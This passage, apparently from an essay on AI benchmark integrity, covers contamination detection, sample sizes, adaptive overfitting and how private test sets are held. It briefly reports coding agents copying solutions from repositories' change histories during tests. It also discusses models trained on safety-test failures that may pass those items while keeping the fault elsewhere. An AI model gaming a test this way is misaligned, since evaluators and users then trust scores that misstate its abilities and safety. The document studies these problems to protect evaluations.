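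Rewordings of the original items make an even weaker comparison set for detecting a leak. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) leaked 100 GSM8K questions into each of four small models. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen, because the numbers and answers were the same. An auditor comparing the two versions would have seen a gap of only 6 points, and for one of the four models the gap favored the rewordings.

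These experiments all planted concentrated leaks in fairly small models during fine-tuning, so their numbers probably overstate how much a stray web page inflates a large model's score. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) instead planted benchmark questions throughout a model's initial training, repeating them 4 to 144 times. It replicated an earlier experiment in which the effect of the leaked questions could fade as training continued.

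### Other causes of a gap

A twin may be harder than the original, so the gap that a clean model shows on the same two sets has to be subtracted. *CoEval* (2026) trained a small model until it had memorised 200 science questions. The model then scored 100% on those questions and 74% on fresh ones, a gap of 26 points. The gap was about 10 points before that training, so memorisation accounts for about 16. No clean copy exists for a commercial model. Models older than the public test can stand in for one, but they are usually much weaker, and their failures on questions that are too hard for them don't show how difficult a modern model would find those questions.

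A difference in difficulty can also create a gap between scores on the full test and scores on its clean items. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, removed tasks from SWE-bench Verified when the fix was probably in a model's training data. The best submission's score fell from 78.8% on all 500 tasks to 74.7% on the remaining 174. But the remaining tasks were also harder, as 14% of them would take a person one to four hours, compared with 8% of the full test. With the original mix of difficulty restored, the score on the remaining tasks would be 77.6%, so most of the fall comes from the harder mix rather than contamination. The study also found that the relative drop shrank from 42.5% for a 2023 model to 5.2% for a 2025 one. Some of that trend may have the same cause, since weaker models lose more when the mix gets harder.

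In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken, and withdrew the company's advice to use that benchmark instead of SWE-bench Verified. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that after repairs to Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the average pass rate on one task rose from 5% to 80%. On another task it fell from 53% to 37%, because the faulty grader had accepted wrong answers.

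If a twin has 10 percentage points more unpassable items than the public test, a model that solves 70% of sound items will score 7 points lower on the twin for that reason alone. Evaluators should therefore audit both tests the same way and drop faulty items before comparing scores. Faulty items also let a leak inflate scores more, because a model that has memorized the hidden tests can pass items that a model relying on skill alone would fail.

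Coding agents can also copy an answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models took solutions from the projects' own change histories. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a setup that prevents this by deleting all later history and blocking network access. If a model still has an advantage on the public test with those precautions in place, copying during the test does not explain it.

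Training for the task type is harder to classify, because it breaks no rule. A developer who adds thousands of multiple-choice questions to the training data will raise scores on every multiple-choice test, even without having seen any of the tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023. With the same amount of training compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K. After the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same practice questions, the difference shrank to half a point on each test.

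The researchers also checked whether memorised questions could explain the newer models' lead. On two other benchmarks, the evaluator usually compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. The newer models had no advantage in this format, but they did when the same questions were presented as multiple choice. Since the questions had not changed, this points to practice with the multiple-choice format.

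A twin test can't detect practice for the task type, because that practice raises scores on the public test and the twin alike. To separate its effect from that of leaked items, an evaluator needs a third test of the same ability in a different format. If a model scores higher on the public test than on the twin, that points to exposure of particular items. If it does well on both but poorly on the third test, practice for the task type is the more likely reason.

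### How many items a comparison needs

A model will score slightly differently by chance even on a perfectly matched twin. For two independent sets of *n* items each and a model with accuracy *p*, the standard error of the gap between the two scores is the square root of 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. By convention, a gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens by chance only 5% of the time.

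A real gap can still fall short of that line through bad luck. *Power* is the probability that a comparison detects a gap of a given size. For 80% power, the true gap *d* must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, which gives

*n* = 2.8² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

With an accuracy of 70% and a gap of 5 points, this is 7.84 × 0.42 / 0.0025, or about 1,300 items in each set. GSM1k is close to that size, with 1,205 items.

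| Items in each set | Smallest significant gap | True gap detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 11.6 points | 16.6 points |
| 300 | 7.3 points | 10.5 points |
| 500 | 5.7 points | 8.1 points |
| 1,000 | 4.0 points | 5.7 points |
| 1,300 | 3.5 points | 5.0 points |

With 120 items in each set, a gap must reach about 12 points to be significant, and a true 12-point gap would be missed about half the time. If a small twin set shows no significant gap, that rules out only a very large leak. If the gap is significant, it is likely to be an overestimate, because samples that exaggerate the gap by chance are more likely to reach the threshold.

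A large public test reduces the number of new items needed by at most about half. Even with an unlimited public set, the twin would need about 660 items to detect a 5-point gap. Running the model several times on each item doesn't remove this requirement, because repeated runs average out the model's own variation but not the chance differences in which questions the evaluator drew. The number needed also depends on the model's accuracy, and 300 items in each set are enough for a model that scores around 95%.

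Pairing each public item with a reworded version needs far fewer items than comparing two independent sets, because the two versions are about equally hard and most of the chance variation cancels out. With 200 pairs, Opoku and Banahene put the smallest detectable gap for one of their models at 5.7 points, compared with about 13 points for two independent sets of 200 items at 70% accuracy. But in their own experiment, comparing against reworded items missed about three-quarters of the leak's effect, so the estimate can be precise and still far too low. Newly written problems cost more to write, but a model cannot answer them by remembering the old answers.

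## How repeated scoring wears out a test without any leak

Adaptive overfitting can happen even on a fully secret test, because developers can learn something about the answer key from every score. Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no items in a fixed order, and the evaluator reports how many answers were right. A developer answers "yes" throughout and gets 520. The developer then changes the first answer to "no". If the score rises to 521, the correct answer is "no", and if it falls to 519, the correct answer is "yes". By repeating this for each item, the developer can recover the whole key in about 1,000 submissions.

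An evaluator would notice anyone who did this, but a developer who keeps only the changes that raise a score uses the same information, just less efficiently.

### When reuse is harmless

Reuse does little damage if the developer chose all the models before seeing any score. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on machine learning competitions, start from a standard result for this case. If a developer fixes *k* models in advance and tests them on *n* randomly drawn items, then with probability at least 1 − δ every score lies within

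√( ln(2*k*/δ) / 2*n* )

of that model's true accuracy. With 1,000 items and δ set to 5%, this allows an error of 4.3 percentage points for one model and 6.4 points for 100.

The formula comes from adding up small risks. A random draw of items has only a tiny chance of inflating any given model's score by a large amount, and with *k* models the chance of inflating at least one score that much is at most *k* times as large. This reasoning requires that the draw did not influence which models took the test. Once a developer builds the next model in response to earlier scores, the items have helped shape that model, and the formula no longer applies to it.

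*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) extends the bound by counting every model that the developer might have built after any feedback they might have received. If the feedback fits into *b* bits, there are at most 2^*b* such models, so 2^*b* replaces *k*. A score out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so 100 scores take about 1,000 bits. The formula then allows an error of 59 points, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

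### Scoring 60% by guessing

Blum and Hardt show that an attack requiring no knowledge of the subject can produce errors much larger than the fixed-model bound. In a slightly stronger version, a developer submits 100 random answer sheets to the 1,000-item test. By chance, their scores land an average of 1.3 points above or below 50%. The developer flips every sheet that scored below 50%, swapping each "yes" and "no", so a score of 48% becomes 52%. The 100 sheets now average 51.3%. For the final submission, the developer answers each item with the majority answer from these sheets.

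On a typical item, 51.3 of the 100 sheets are right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The majority is wrong when fewer than half the sheets are right. That threshold is about a quarter of a standard deviation below the average, so this happens about 40% of the time. The final sheet therefore scores about 60%, whereas it would score 50% on fresh items.

| Random sheets submitted | Error allowed if all sheets were fixed in advance | Score of the majority vote |
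|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 points | 53% |
| 100 | 6.4 points | 60% |
| 1,000 | 7.3 points | 79% |
| 10,000 | 8.0 points | 99% |

Blum and Hardt's own version keeps only the sheets that score at least half, and would reach about 57% after 100 submissions. Rounding the published scores stops the attack only if the rounding is coarser than about 1/√*n*, or 3 points on this test.

Dwork and colleagues got a similar result from steps that look like ordinary research. They simulated a training set and a test set of 10,000 examples each, with random labels, so no method could truly beat 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the test set. The analyst's only mistake was using the test set both to choose the variables and to grade the classifier.

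### The best of ten equal models

A developer who publishes the best-scoring of several versions of a model also inflates its score. If ten versions each have a true accuracy of 50% and the test has 500 items, the standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.24 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top version would score about 3.4 points above its true accuracy. The best of 100 would score 5.6 points above.

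Versions of one model tend to get the same questions right, so their scores are seldom independent, and this reduces the inflation. If the ten models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the inflation falls from 3.4 to 2.4 points. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how large a lead must be to count as significant. They find that 27 related versions raise this threshold as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would, depending on how similar the related versions are.

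In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the top score is inflated on real leaderboards. They repeatedly drew random sets of tasks from a benchmark, ranked the models on each set, and measured how far the winning model's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After scaling this excess to the benchmark's size, they estimated inflation of 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, where two systems tied for first place with 79.2%, the estimate was 0.9 points. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

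Hiding the items does not prevent this effect, because it comes from which items happen to be in the test. The effect also matters only for gaps large enough to be meaningful. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbours on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models, and found that the gap was not significant for 391 of them, even before adjusting for selection.

Picking the best scorer is still a sensible way to choose a model, but the score reported for it is wrong, and a single run on fresh items corrects that. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026) did this in October for a Tamil language model. Their paper, *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, reports that the model chose the right tool on all 25 prompts of one test, and discloses that they had used this test to pick the version for release. They fixed that version before running the main comparison, which used 100 prompts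 they had kept sealed.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, shows users two anonymous answers to their own question, asks which is better, and turns the votes into a rating for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions on the site and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

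*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a test of this advantage in which two identical copies of a Cohere model were entered. One was rated 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference was only noise. That is correct, but a company that can test many copies and keep the highest-rated one benefits from that noise.

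The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues' simulation is hard to rely on, since their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena points out that the result depends on how much variation the researchers chose to assume. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Picking the best of many equally good models would produce a gain of roughly that size. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 would be rated about 14 points too high.

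Real versions of a model differ in quality as well as luck. Two variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between them. A company that tests both can release the one users prefer, which LMArena regards as a legitimate use of the site. LMArena notes that the inflation in the score fades as new votes arrive. If a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

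LMArena's first reply stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison, a software developer and widely read blogger, objected that this doesn't address the main problem, because a company can still try dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best. LMArena seems to be right that the inflation from luck is modest and temporary. But its critics are right about disclosure, since readers can't correct for that inflation without knowing how many versions a company tried.

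### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed a way to answer many questions about a hidden test set while revealing very little of it. They call the hidden set a holdout, and their algorithm is called Thresholdout. The developer has a training set from the same source as the holdout and can do anything with it, but can reach the holdout only through the algorithm. For each model the developer asks about, it works as follows:

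1. It computes the model's score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the training score. Random noise blurs the threshold slightly.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

In the second step, the developer learns only that the two scores roughly agree. This reveals so little that such answers barely wear out the holdout. The noise in the third step hides the influence of individual items, so an attacker cannot add up tiny differences as in the guessing attack. The number of permitted queries can grow exponentially with the number of holdout items *n*, as long as fewer than roughly *n*² models overfit the training set.

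These results describe growth rates, and their constants are very large. For 100 queries, answers within 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem requires about 1.4 million items. Dwork and colleagues say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. In their simulation with random labels, much looser settings still kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%.

For language models, a public practice set would have to serve as the training set. If a model has memorised the practice set, its scores on that set and on the secret test will differ on every query, which will soon use up the budget.

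### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is simpler because it keeps an accurate score only for the best submission so far, rather than for every submission. The organiser sets a step size, say 2 points. If the record is 70% and a new submission scores 71.5%, the leaderboard still shows 70%. If the next one scores 72.6%, it beats the record by more than one step, so the leaderboard shows its score rounded to the nearest step, 72%.

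With steps of 2 points, the record can rise only about 50 times, however many models people submit. For most submissions, the developer learns only that the model did not set a record, so the feedback takes few bits to describe, which keeps the bound small.

The Ladder does not cap submissions. Its worst-case error grows in proportion to (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3), so going from 100 to 10,000 submissions raises it by about a quarter. With ordinary scores, the error from the guessing attack grows with √*k*, so the same increase in submissions would raise it tenfold if scores had no ceiling. This guarantee, too, is loose for tests of normal size, and for 100 submissions on 1,000 items the Ladder's bound still permits an error of more than 30 points.

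In experiments, the Ladder did much better than that. Blum and Hardt ran the guessing attack on 4,000 items against a version that sets the step by a significance test. The final score was off by no more than the best random answer sheet would be by luck alone. They also used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions, and the rankings barely changed.

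A participant with several accounts can weaken the Ladder if each account has its own record. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed for a given accuracy rises in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt mention a version that avoids this problem by keeping one record for each rank on the leaderboard.

Most language model leaderboards publish scores for several tasks, which makes the wear from repeated scoring harder to fix. A submission that sets no overall record may still be the best at coding, or the best for a reader who gives coding double weight. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that the number of items needed grows only with log *k* if the number of criteria is fixed, but with √*k* once the number of criteria reaches the order of log *k*.

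They also attacked four language model benchmarks without seeing any answers. Each submission was a router, a program that chooses which of two language models answers each question. These routers chose at random. After up to 32,768 submissions, they combined routers by majority vote. When the leaderboard showed only new overall records, the final router came first on the reused items but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials on average. The share rose to 95% when the leaderboard also showed the task scores of every submission that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every task. These figures show what is possible rather than what is typical, since no ordinary developer submits 30,000 random routers.

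Automated development makes large numbers of submissions more likely. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) deals with AI agents that modify themselves and use a benchmark to decide which changes to keep. Its method reveals to the agent only whether it may keep a change, and divides the permitted error among all possible sequences of these decisions.

### Why heavily used benchmarks have held up

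If the worst case were typical, the most popular tests in machine learning would have become useless long ago. Researchers had tuned image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for about ten years when Recht and colleagues built a new test set by the original procedure (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new photographs. They also rebuilt the test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and accuracy there fell by 3 to 15 points.

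This drop probably happened mostly because the new images differed slightly from the old ones and were harder. Adaptive overfitting does not explain most of it. If years of tuning had fitted models to quirks of the old test, the leading models should have lost their lead on the new one, but the order of the models stayed almost the same and gains on the old test mostly carried over.

Kaggle's competitions offer a more direct check, because the site scores entries on one part of the test data during a contest and decides the final ranking on another. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues studied more than a hundred of these competitions and found little sign of serious overfitting to the first part. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, most of them Kaggle staff, write in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) that this result surprised them. They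 now consider leaked data the bigger danger, and would treat a test as leaked as soon as anyone sends it to a model over a network.

Researchers have offered several reasons why reuse did so little harm. Blum and Hardt suggest that people mostly react to clear improvements over the previous best, so they informally follow the same rule as the Ladder. Models trained on the same data also make similar predictions, so a thousand submissions explore far fewer than a thousand different possibilities. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) also cites work showing that reuse causes less bias when each question has many possible answers. Random guesses are right about half the time on yes-or-no items, but only about one time in a thousand when there are a thousand categories, as in ImageNet.

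Another explanation in the same paper is that an expert could build most successful models from a short description. If 50 bits are enough, there are at most 2^50 such models, and the extended formula allows an error of only 2 points on a test with 50,000 items. With 1,000 items, it allows 14 points. Many language model tests are closer to the smaller size, so ImageNet's good record is only partly reassuring for them.

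Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, deliberately tuned models on the test set to measure the effect. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and compared the combination that did best on the test set with the one that did best on a separate validation set. On CIFAR-10 the two were identical in 48% of runs. In most of the cases they report, the gain from using the test set was smaller than the normal variation between runs, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

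The theoretical bounds are therefore far too pessimistic for ordinary development. Reusing a test is unlikely to change the ranking of clearly different models. Reuse matters more when a developer claims a lead of one or two points on a few hundred items, or has a strong reason to game the score.

### Choosing a safe model and training on a safety test

A developer whose model fails a safety test can reject the model or train it on the failures. Rejecting it uses up much less of the test. Picking one of eight candidate models by score reveals at most 3 bits about the items. On a 500-item test, this raises the bound on the score's error from 6.1 points for a single fixed model to 7.6 points for the best of eight. The bits add up if the developer builds each new set of candidates from the last winner. After ten such rounds, the total is at most 30 bits and the bound is about 16 points.

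Training has no such limit, since it can adjust billions of parameters to fit the wording of each item and its desired answer. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary benchmarks, not safety tests. Fregonara and colleagues trained models directly on the test items, and accuracy reached 98.9% to 100%. Training on similar items also has a large effect. Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture with 70% Chatbot Arena data, and its win rate against a fixed opponent on Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its MMLU score fell slightly.

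Choosing the best-scoring model even once can mislead when failures are rare. Suppose ten models each fail 2% of the time, and a developer tests all of them on the same 500 items. On average, the best-scoring model will fail only five or six items, a rate of about 1.1%. An error of 0.9 percentage points would hardly matter on a maths test, but here it makes the model look almost twice as safe as it is.

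The test still works as a filter after many rejections, though, provided the developer builds each new candidate independently of the earlier results. Suppose a fifth of all candidate models have a dangerous fault, and the test catches 90% of those and passes every sound model. Of 100 candidates, 80 sound ones and 2 faulty ones pass, so 2.4% of the models that pass are faulty. That share stays the same however many models the developer rejects first.

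Training on the failures invalidates the 90% detection rate. The model may lose the fault, or it may learn to behave well on these items and keep the fault elsewhere. Either change raises the score, so the evaluator needs unseen items to find out which one happened.

The evaluator can influence which of these the developer does. Reporting only a pass or fail reveals one bit but gives the developer little idea what to fix. A transcript of each failure reveals the test items. A reasonable compromise is to describe the type of failure in general terms, and to use one set of items for choosing between models and another, sealed set for the final result. This works only if developers cannot use the sealed set as a second practice test, so evaluators limit the number of attempts or, like ARC Prize, forbid using hidden items as a development tool.

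## Private test sets and who holds them

A private test set stays private only if a holder controls it from when the first item is written until the last result is published. The holder stores the items, decides which models to test, runs and grades the tests, and chooses what to publish. Items can leak at any of these steps. Outsiders cannot see the items, so they have to judge the scores by how the holder behaves.

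### How ARC Prize runs its hidden sets

ARC-AGI-2 consists of small grid puzzles, all written by people, each with its own rule for the test-taker to work out. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report that between 2 and 10 members of the public tried each task and that at least two people solved each task in the final sets. This check removes unsolvable puzzles without publishing them. It shows hidden tasks to strangers, but the Berlin exam data suggest that people remember little of what they see.

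ARC Prize divides the tasks into three tiers. Anyone can download the public ones. The semi-private set has 120 tasks, which ARC Prize sends to commercial APIs under the zero-data-retention rule that delayed its test of Fable 5. Another 120 tasks form the fully private set, which only a few trusted parties can access.

ARC Prize uses its fully private set to pick the winners of its Kaggle competition, where teams submit code. The 2025 competition drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams. The running leaderboard showed scores on the semi-private tasks, so the repeated feedback leaked information about those tasks rather than the fully private ones. The winner scored 24% on the fully private set. A model that runs only on its developer's computers can't be tested on that set without sending the tasks to the developer, which would make the set semi-private.

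ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* also requires a commercial API to earn more than $10 million a month before it can take the semi-private test, on the theory that a company with that much business has to build models that work well in general. ARC Prize runs the test itself, once at each reasoning level, with web search switched off. It spends at most $10,000 on it, or about $83 per task on a 120-task set. A single run leaves random variation in the score, but averaging several runs is expensive. One system that ARC Prize verified in 2025 cost $31 per task, so three runs of 120 tasks would have cost over $11,000.

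ARC Prize publishes a score within 30 days of the model's release, or within 30 days of the test if the model is already out. Sponsors cannot delay publication. ARC Prize's policy sets no deadline for a model that is never released, so a company could in principle have several versions tested and release only the best, as some did on Chatbot Arena. ARC Prize discourages this by refusing to serve as a development tool, but its policy does not require it to disclose how many unreleased versions it has tested.

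### Is a 3-point band wide enough?

Outside developers can submit systems to ARC Prize, which verifies a few of the best on the semi-private set. ARC Prize accepts a semi-private score only if it is close to the system's score on the public tasks, since a large gap could mean the developer tuned the system to the public tasks. The two scores may differ by up to 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

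The 3-point band for ARC-AGI-2 is much narrower than the gaps that chance produces. Suppose the public evaluation set also has 120 tasks and a system's true success rate is 50% on both sets. The standard error of the gap between its two scores is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 120), or 6.5 points. The scores would land within 3 points of each other only about 35% of the time, so ARC Prize would wrongly reject about two in three such systems. About 55% would pass at a true rate of 90% on both sets, and 90% would pass only at a true rate of about 98%.

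Matching the two sets for difficulty reduces chance gaps in scores, and ARC Prize describes the ARC-AGI-2 sets as closely calibrated. But for 95% of honest systems with a 50% success rate to pass, the matching would have to remove roughly 95% of the variance in the gap. That is implausible, because puzzles that people find equally hard may not be equally hard for a model.

Widening the band to about 13 points would let 95% of honest systems pass, but also about two-thirds of systems whose public score was inflated by 10 points. Sets of 120 tasks are too small for this check to work well at any width.

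ARC-AGI-3's band for the difference between public and semi-private scores can reward overfitting. The public tasks are harder, so a system that hasn't been tuned to them should score lower on them than on the semi-private tasks. If a developer tunes a system to the public tasks, its public score rises towards its semi-private score. ARC Prize could avoid rewarding this by centering the band on the gap it expects without such tuning.

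ARC Prize also tracks the gap over time and treats a narrowing as a possible sign that the semi-private set has leaked. This makes sense for ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier, but on ARC-AGI-3 a leak would widen the gap.

### FrontierMath and its owner

Epoch AI, a research group, runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI owns the original problems, although Epoch uses them to rank OpenAI's models against its competitors'.

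Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms on which OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI could read all the statements and all but 50 of the solutions. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which it did not have when it announced the benchmark in November 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying for them, and Epoch later acknowledged that it should have told them more.

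In its reply to critics in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong, Epoch mentions a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. These exchanges contain no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders cannot check whether it kept a verbal promise. The holdout is a better safeguard because Epoch can compare scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI has and hasn't seen.

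Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* makes this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI had solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, the main part of the benchmark. The model solved 52% of those and 42% of the other 53. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held back. Neither difference was statistically significant. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, the gap there would have needed to be about 15 points to be significant, so the comparison can rule out only a large leak.

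The held-out problems are also not fully secret. OpenAI has the statements of those in Tiers 1–3 and could ask its own experts to solve them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a round of testing in which Epoch entered all 48 Tier 4 problems into the web apps of several models, including GPT-5 Pro. OpenAI therefore received the text of the 20 held-out problems, but not their solutions. Unlike ARC Prize, Epoch left web search on, because looking up papers is a normal part of mathematics.

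### Other ways to hold a private set

Scale AI splits SWE-Bench Pro, a test of longer programming tasks, into 731 public tasks, 276 commercial tasks from 18 codebases that Scale obtained from startups, and 858 held-out tasks (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025). The public and held-out tasks come from open-source projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. Scale expects this legal risk to keep companies from training on the code. But as with SWE-bench Verified, the code is already on the web, so the held-out set mainly hides which tasks Scale chose. The commercial code is unpublished, but whenever Scale tests a commercial model, it has to send parts of that code to the model's provider.

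Models do worse on the commercial tasks. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public set and 14.9% on the commercial set, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. Morph's *SWE-Bench Pro*, a vendor's page that uses Scale's figures from September 2026, puts GPT-5.4 at 43.4% on the commercial set, 15.7 points below its public score. Contamination could explain these gaps, but so could harder code. Results on the held-out set would help distinguish between these explanations because its tasks mirror the public ones, but Scale does not publish them.

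Scale AI comes closest to treating a test as single-use on its SEAL leaderboards, which rank models on unpublished questions. By default, it lists a model only if it is the first from its developer to receive the questions, so the developer's next model needs a new set. Scale sometimes makes an exception for a major launch if it thinks the risk of overfitting is low, but it greys out the result. These exceptions keep the leaderboards current but favor companies whose launches count as major.

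In NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test, companies submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on images that the companies never see. According to Truong and colleagues, NIST often keeps the images secret even after the evaluation ends. This arrangement protects test items much better than a promise to delete logs, but it requires developers to hand over working software, which the owner of a leading language model may refuse to do.

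AITE extends this approach to other kinds of AI. NIST (2026) announced on 27 July that organisations could supply an original dataset, closed to everyone else, and a task to perform on it. Model developers submit models for NIST to test. The first three tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, and use models that handle images and text. An organisation that supplies data learns how well leading models do on its problem, so it has a reason to contribute items that NIST would otherwise have to produce. The data provider also knows the answers, so a company that joined as both data provider and model developer would have to stay out of its own test.

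Some benchmarks publish some of their questions and hold back the rest. Humanity's Last Exam, a large test of expert-written academic questions, published most of its questions and kept a private set to check for overfitting. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) keeps most of its questions private, publishing only 30 of its 142 questions on Australian clinical rules. The 28 models tested scored on average 3.8 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. This gap gives a baseline for later models, as with NitiBench+.

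The public questions in AusClinBench count towards the main score, unlike the examples that Burkert and colleagues released from M-GATE. An average-scoring model that memorised all 30 public questions would gain about 7 points. The hidden questions were also less protected in some tests than in others. Epstein tested most models through a service that let the tester refuse data collection by providers, but ran three Claude models through a subscription that offered no such control over individual calls.

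| Test | Who besides the holder can read hidden items | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI, semi-private set | Providers of the tested models, while they process the calls | Separate public tasks |
| ARC-AGI, fully private set | A few trusted parties | Separate public tasks |
| FrontierMath | OpenAI, including most solutions; other providers see the statements during tests | 12 public problems |
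| SWE-Bench Pro, commercial set | The startups that supplied the code and providers of the tested models | 731 public tasks from other projects |
| SEAL | Providers of the tested models | Methods and scores |
| NIST face recognition tests | None of the companies under test | Protocols and reports |
| AITE | The organisation that supplied the data | Task specifications |
| AusClinBench | Providers of the tested models | 30 public questions |

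### What outsiders cannot check

A closed test can contain many faulty items for a long time without its users finding out. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimates that the benchmark's error rate at release was 7%. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 the next month. Together these made up 42% of the original 350.

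Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the corrections raised all the scores but left the ranking of models similar. The errors therefore mattered little to buyers who only wanted to know which model was best, but anyone who used the scores to judge how close AI was to research mathematics had underestimated it for up to a year and a half.

Publishing the items helps, but does not ensure that anyone finds or fixes the faults quickly. SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks came out in September 2025, and in July 2026 OpenAI reported that about 30% of them were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, includes an account by an independent auditor who judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, told the maintainers and got no reply. Both discoveries probably came when they did partly because tools had improved, since OpenAI notes that current models make such flaws easier to find.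 Still, two outside parties could examine the public tasks, while only Scale and its partners can examine the 276 commercial tasks, which Scale built by much the same process.

The holder may also have a financial interest in the results. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) includes Scale among the organisations that hide some or all of their evaluation process. Scale also sells training data to AI developers. Truong and colleagues warn that this data may resemble the tasks on Scale's tests, which would give its customers an advantage even if nobody leaked a question.

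ARC Prize also takes money from companies it tests. When it announced ARC Prize Verified, five AI labs had agreed to fund work on ARC-AGI-3. It names its donors and denies them access to the hidden sets. Board members and staff with an interest in a lab must withdraw from decisions about that lab. An academic panel reviews the policy but does not check every result. Outsiders still have to trust ARC Prize to follow its rules, but they know the rules and the donors, which FrontierMath's contributors did not in 2024.

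Private tests benefit some developers more than others. OpenAI can compare its models' failures on most FrontierMath problems with the solutions, and its competitors cannot. This advantage has not kept OpenAI in first place. Anthropic's Fable 5 led the corrected benchmark in June 2026, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* pages describe a newer collection of unsolved problems. Epoch charges for access to the programs that check solutions to these problems and promises not to give any organisation exclusive access. ARC Prize's revenue threshold also creates inequality, because it keeps small companies with closed models off its main leaderboard.

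### Private content, public design

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. They define content as the questions, the answer keys, the rule for matching responses to keys and the method of combining item scores. Design is the ability the test should measure and the evidence that the test measures it. Their precedent is the SAT, run by the College Board, which keeps live questions secret but publishes the test specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

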